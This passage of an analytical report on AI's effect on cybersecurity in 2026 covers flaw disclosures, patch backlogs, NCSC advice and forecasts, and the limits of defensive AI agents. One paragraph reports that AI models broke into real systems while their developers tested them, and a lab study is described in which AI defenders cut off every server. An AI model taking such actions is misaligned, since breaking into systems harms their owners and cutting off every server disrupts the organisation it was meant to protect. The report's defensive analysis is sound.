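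The monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives an increase of almost 100%, probably because that figure compares the same months of each year. If so, attackers exploited only about 70 flaws in the first eight months of 2025 and about 57 in the last four. That would mean the rate had already reached about 14 a month by the end of 2025, and much of the increase came before the leap in AI models that began in April 2026.

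British officials also see the surge in disclosures as evidence that AI is transforming cybersecurity. In November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the NCSC's warning of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents within months, but added that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Google's count is consistent with that observation, because exploitation rose by less than disclosures did. The count also measures flaws in use rather than attacks, and criminals can use one flaw against a single organisation or against thousands.

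### The repair backlog

New security flaws are appearing faster than organisations can repair them. Greig reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In September CISA put the year's total at more than 67,000, and experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. The total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

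Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck, and that share has barely changed. At a constant share, twice as many recorded flaws means twice as many exploited ones. The share also implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far this year, ten times Google's count to August, so the two companies must be applying very different criteria. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, and a broader definition makes its list longer.

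If attackers use only 1.4% of flaws, a team that repairs flaws at random would fix about 70 unused ones for each one in use. Choosing which flaws to fix therefore matters more than fixing them faster, but the choice may be getting harder. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, which is one of the properties that normally give a flaw top priority.

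Organisations were already falling behind on repairing flaws before the surge began. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, cites Verizon's findings that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier and that the mean time to fully repair one rose from 32 to 43 days. Tenable, which contributed data to Verizon and sells software for managing such flaws, also reports an 11-day increase but calls the figure a median.

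A standard result about queues, Little's law, shows what the two findings mean together. In a stable queue,

flaws waiting = new flaws per day × average days to repair.

If 50% more critical flaws arrive and each stays open for 43 days instead of 32, a typical organisation would have about twice as many open at any moment as it had a year earlier (1.5 × 43/32 ≈ 2). The estimate is rough because the backlog was growing, and because the 50% may refer to flaws already waiting, in which case the backlog grew by only half.

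The 43-day average is not directly comparable with the 48 hours that the fastest attackers needed, because most flaws never attract an attacker and a competent team repairs the dangerous ones first. But Google Cloud advises customers to block a newly disclosed flaw within 24 hours and install the full patch within 72 hours, and an organisation that averages 43 days is far from meeting that advice.

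The people who write the patches are also overloaded. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Many of the reports may be recent, and the true share could be higher because a maintainer can repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

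CIS describes flaw-reporting programmes that have closed because they received too many reports, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. It compares the situation to stagflation because reports keep increasing while repairs do not. When a programme closes, the flaws remain, and an attacker with a similar AI model can look for them too.

### What installed defences catch

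Attack statistics can't show how well a particular company's tools would perform, because nobody knows what the tools missed. A tester can find out by safely carrying out known attack steps on the company's network and checking whether the tools recorded each step, raised an alarm or stopped it. A tool may record a step without raising an alarm, often because nobody has switched on the relevant rule. Investigators can use that record later, but it doesn't help during the attack.

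If each step of an attack has a small chance of raising an alarm, those chances add up over several steps, as they do with an active defender. They add up less if several of the steps happen on one unmonitored machine. An alarm helps only if someone reads it in time and recognises it as more than an isolated event.

In its product evaluations, MITRE replays the methods of known hacking groups against security products whose makers chose to take part and set the products up themselves. The results therefore show what a product can detect when its maker's engineers configure it. A customer who keeps the default settings and leaves some machines uncovered will probably detect less.

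AISI's test was closer to the conditions a customer faces, although it involved only one organisation. It used a copy of AISI's own cloud system, where a basic commercial tool flagged none of the AI agents' activity. Several AI companies also tested other people's defences by accident in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems while their developers were testing them. Most of these break-ins used simple methods, such as trying exposed credentials. These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often defences fail, because nobody has counted the systems that kept the models out. But they do show that some installed defences failed against methods any attacker would have known ten years ago.

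The British government has used advanced AI systems to look for weaknesses in its own networks. The effort, Project DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot and expanded into live government systems. It found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. The government has not said how many of these were real, and AI tools also report weaknesses that do not exist.

### What security teams believe

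Surveys of security staff suggest more cause for alarm about AI than the incident data do. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (April 2026) reported that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats, but that few felt ready to stop them. Darktrace sells AI-based defence, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that defenders are unprepared.

The 87% figure measures what respondents believe they are seeing. Someone who receives a well-written phishing message can rarely tell whether a model wrote it. Mandiant, drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, was much more cautious about what AI had done in 2025. The survey is therefore weak evidence about attackers. It is better evidence of how ready security staff feel, since they know their own feelings, but they may be wrong about how ready they are.

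Self-reports can also be too optimistic. An organisation that has not noticed an intruder will honestly report that it has none, and Mandiant's 48% suggests that this happens often. A low confidence score is not always a bad sign either, because a team that has tested its defences knows more about their gaps than one that has not.

It would be better to ask organisations for something they can look up. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) suggests measuring the time between a supplier releasing a patch and the organisation installing it on its internet-facing systems. Most organisations could work this out from their own records, and a delay of weeks would be a clear sign that they aren't ready.

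### The NCSC's advice

On 1 December 2026, after two models had solved the Zero Energy range, the British agency published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies summarises the advice:

- remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it;
- patch the systems that remain within hours instead of days, and watch them continuously;
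- replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside;
- use passkeys, or a second login check where passkeys are unavailable;
- keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this is new, but it has changed its estimate of the danger of ignoring it. It thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official standards such as Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections. It adds that such attacks would probably be detectable and that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably defeat a hardened network. It also expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, and warns that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of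 date.

Defenders are a long way from ready. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, supported victims in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Constantin reports that most successful attacks relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. Martin says that even state-linked intruders often used flaws for which victims had not installed an available patch in time. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that significant incidents still happen "because the fundamentals are not in place".

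Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", by which he means keeping outdated systems and postponing upgrades to save money. He thinks AI has made it possible to find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale, but has not created new ways to attack. That implies the main obstacle is cost rather than a lack of knowledge. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but lacks the commercial incentives. The government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause.

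Patching within hours is hard for a small organisation. An accountancy firm with eighty staff has nobody on duty at night to install a patch and check that the tax software still works. Its best option is probably to make fewer services reachable from the internet. The firm has more time to patch a service that can't be reached from the internet, because an attacker first has to get in some other way. Automatic updates would help with much of the rest, though an occasional update would be faulty.

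### The assessment to 2028

NCSC publishes its forecasts in its annual review and in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers the period to 2028. NCSC assessments use set phrases for ranges of probability. "Highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, and "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%.

The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. RUSI reports a further judgement that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in outdated technology on a large scale.

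These forecasts are less bold than they sound. A single ransomware attack, even a failed one, would fulfil the first, however small AI's part in the malware. The forecast about outdated technology may already be coming true, because the NCSC reported in November that attackers were using agentic frameworks against old, well-known weaknesses. The forecasts also concern how often attackers will use AI, and give little indication of how much more damage attackers will do.

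The NCSC's earlier assessment, which covered the period to 2027, expected AI to make parts of an intrusion more effective and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) keeps this view, predicting that attackers will gain speed, scale and efficiency but that AI is unlikely to change their goals. If so, defenders can still work out what an intruder will want, such as an accountancy firm's client archive, and protect it first.

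### Why defenders cannot use agents as freely

Even if an agent can attack a network for $168, an agent may not be able to defend one as cheaply. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that the two jobs are too different. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political.

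According to Martin, Chismon argues that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, and AI handles problems of that kind well. A defender's agent often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder. Chismon also argues that a failed exploit usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

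In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a laboratory study, AI defenders made this mistake when they kept the attacker off a 30-machine network by making every server unreachable.

The economics can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability that an alarm is a real attack, B the loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

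p > C / (B + C).

In an invented example, stopping the theft of the client archive would save the accountancy firm £100,000. Locking the bookkeeper's account for an evening costs £100, so it pays to do so even when the probability of an attack is only 0.1%. Disconnecting the whole office in the tax season costs £50,000, so it pays only when the probability exceeds 33%. An agent could reasonably take the first action alone but should ask a person before taking the second.

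In a blog, Chismon proposes judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, most of which affect C. However, the formula leaves out how many mistaken lockouts staff will tolerate. At the 0.1% threshold, 999 out of 1,000 lockouts would be mistakes, and staff would demand an end to them well before there had been that many.

Defenders face many obstacles that a better AI agent wouldn't remove. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists examples from the NCSC, including getting the budget to replace an old server, finding a time when patching won't disrupt work, and getting approval for a firewall change whose effects nobody can predict. Heaton works for a technology advisory firm, which has an interest in telling clients to take advice before they buy, but the examples are convincing.

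The asymmetry is weaker than the maxim suggests, because an attacker who needs to stay hidden can't keep making mistakes either. In its annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's post, the NCSC even argues that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network and can monitor it, change it and decide what behaviour is acceptable. The two positions are compatible, because defenders have advantages that no attacker can match but need money and permission to use them. The NCSC also warns that the advantage "is not a given".

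### What AI-assisted defence has achieved

AI has helped defenders most in finding and fixing software flaws, which is also the defensive work most like an attacker's. A program can check whether a flaw is real and whether the fix works, and engineers can test the new version before any customer runs it.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026) reports that two versions of Chrome released in June 2026 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the 1,036 in the previous 23 versions combined. The average per version rose about twelvefold, from 45 to 536, which Google credits to its internal AI tools. Horne cites similar progress in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where more than a thousand flaws were patched in October.

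Attackers would never have found or used most of these flaws, so the number of fixes doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Chrome is also unusually easy to patch, because Google owns the code, employs the engineers who repair it and can send updates to users automatically. The maintainers in Anthropic's ledger receive reports from outside and often have no staff to deal with them. Many of the edge devices that intruders favour are even harder to patch, because the owner has to install each update and may have to take the device out of service to do it. Edge and security devices accounted for 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited between January and August.

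AI-assisted detection and response are at an earlier stage. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published with the NCSC, lists detecting threats better and making systems harder to break into among the ways AI could help. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and considers the safety of autonomous defensive actions an unsolved research problem.

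The British government is nevertheless funding larger projects. It has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents. Under the plan, the NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, and companies and open-source developers will build agents that work inside organisations. The first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. False alarms do the most harm when they cause something to be blocked, so the project will have to solve the problem Chismon describes before it can act as fast as attackers. Until then, he advises organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way".
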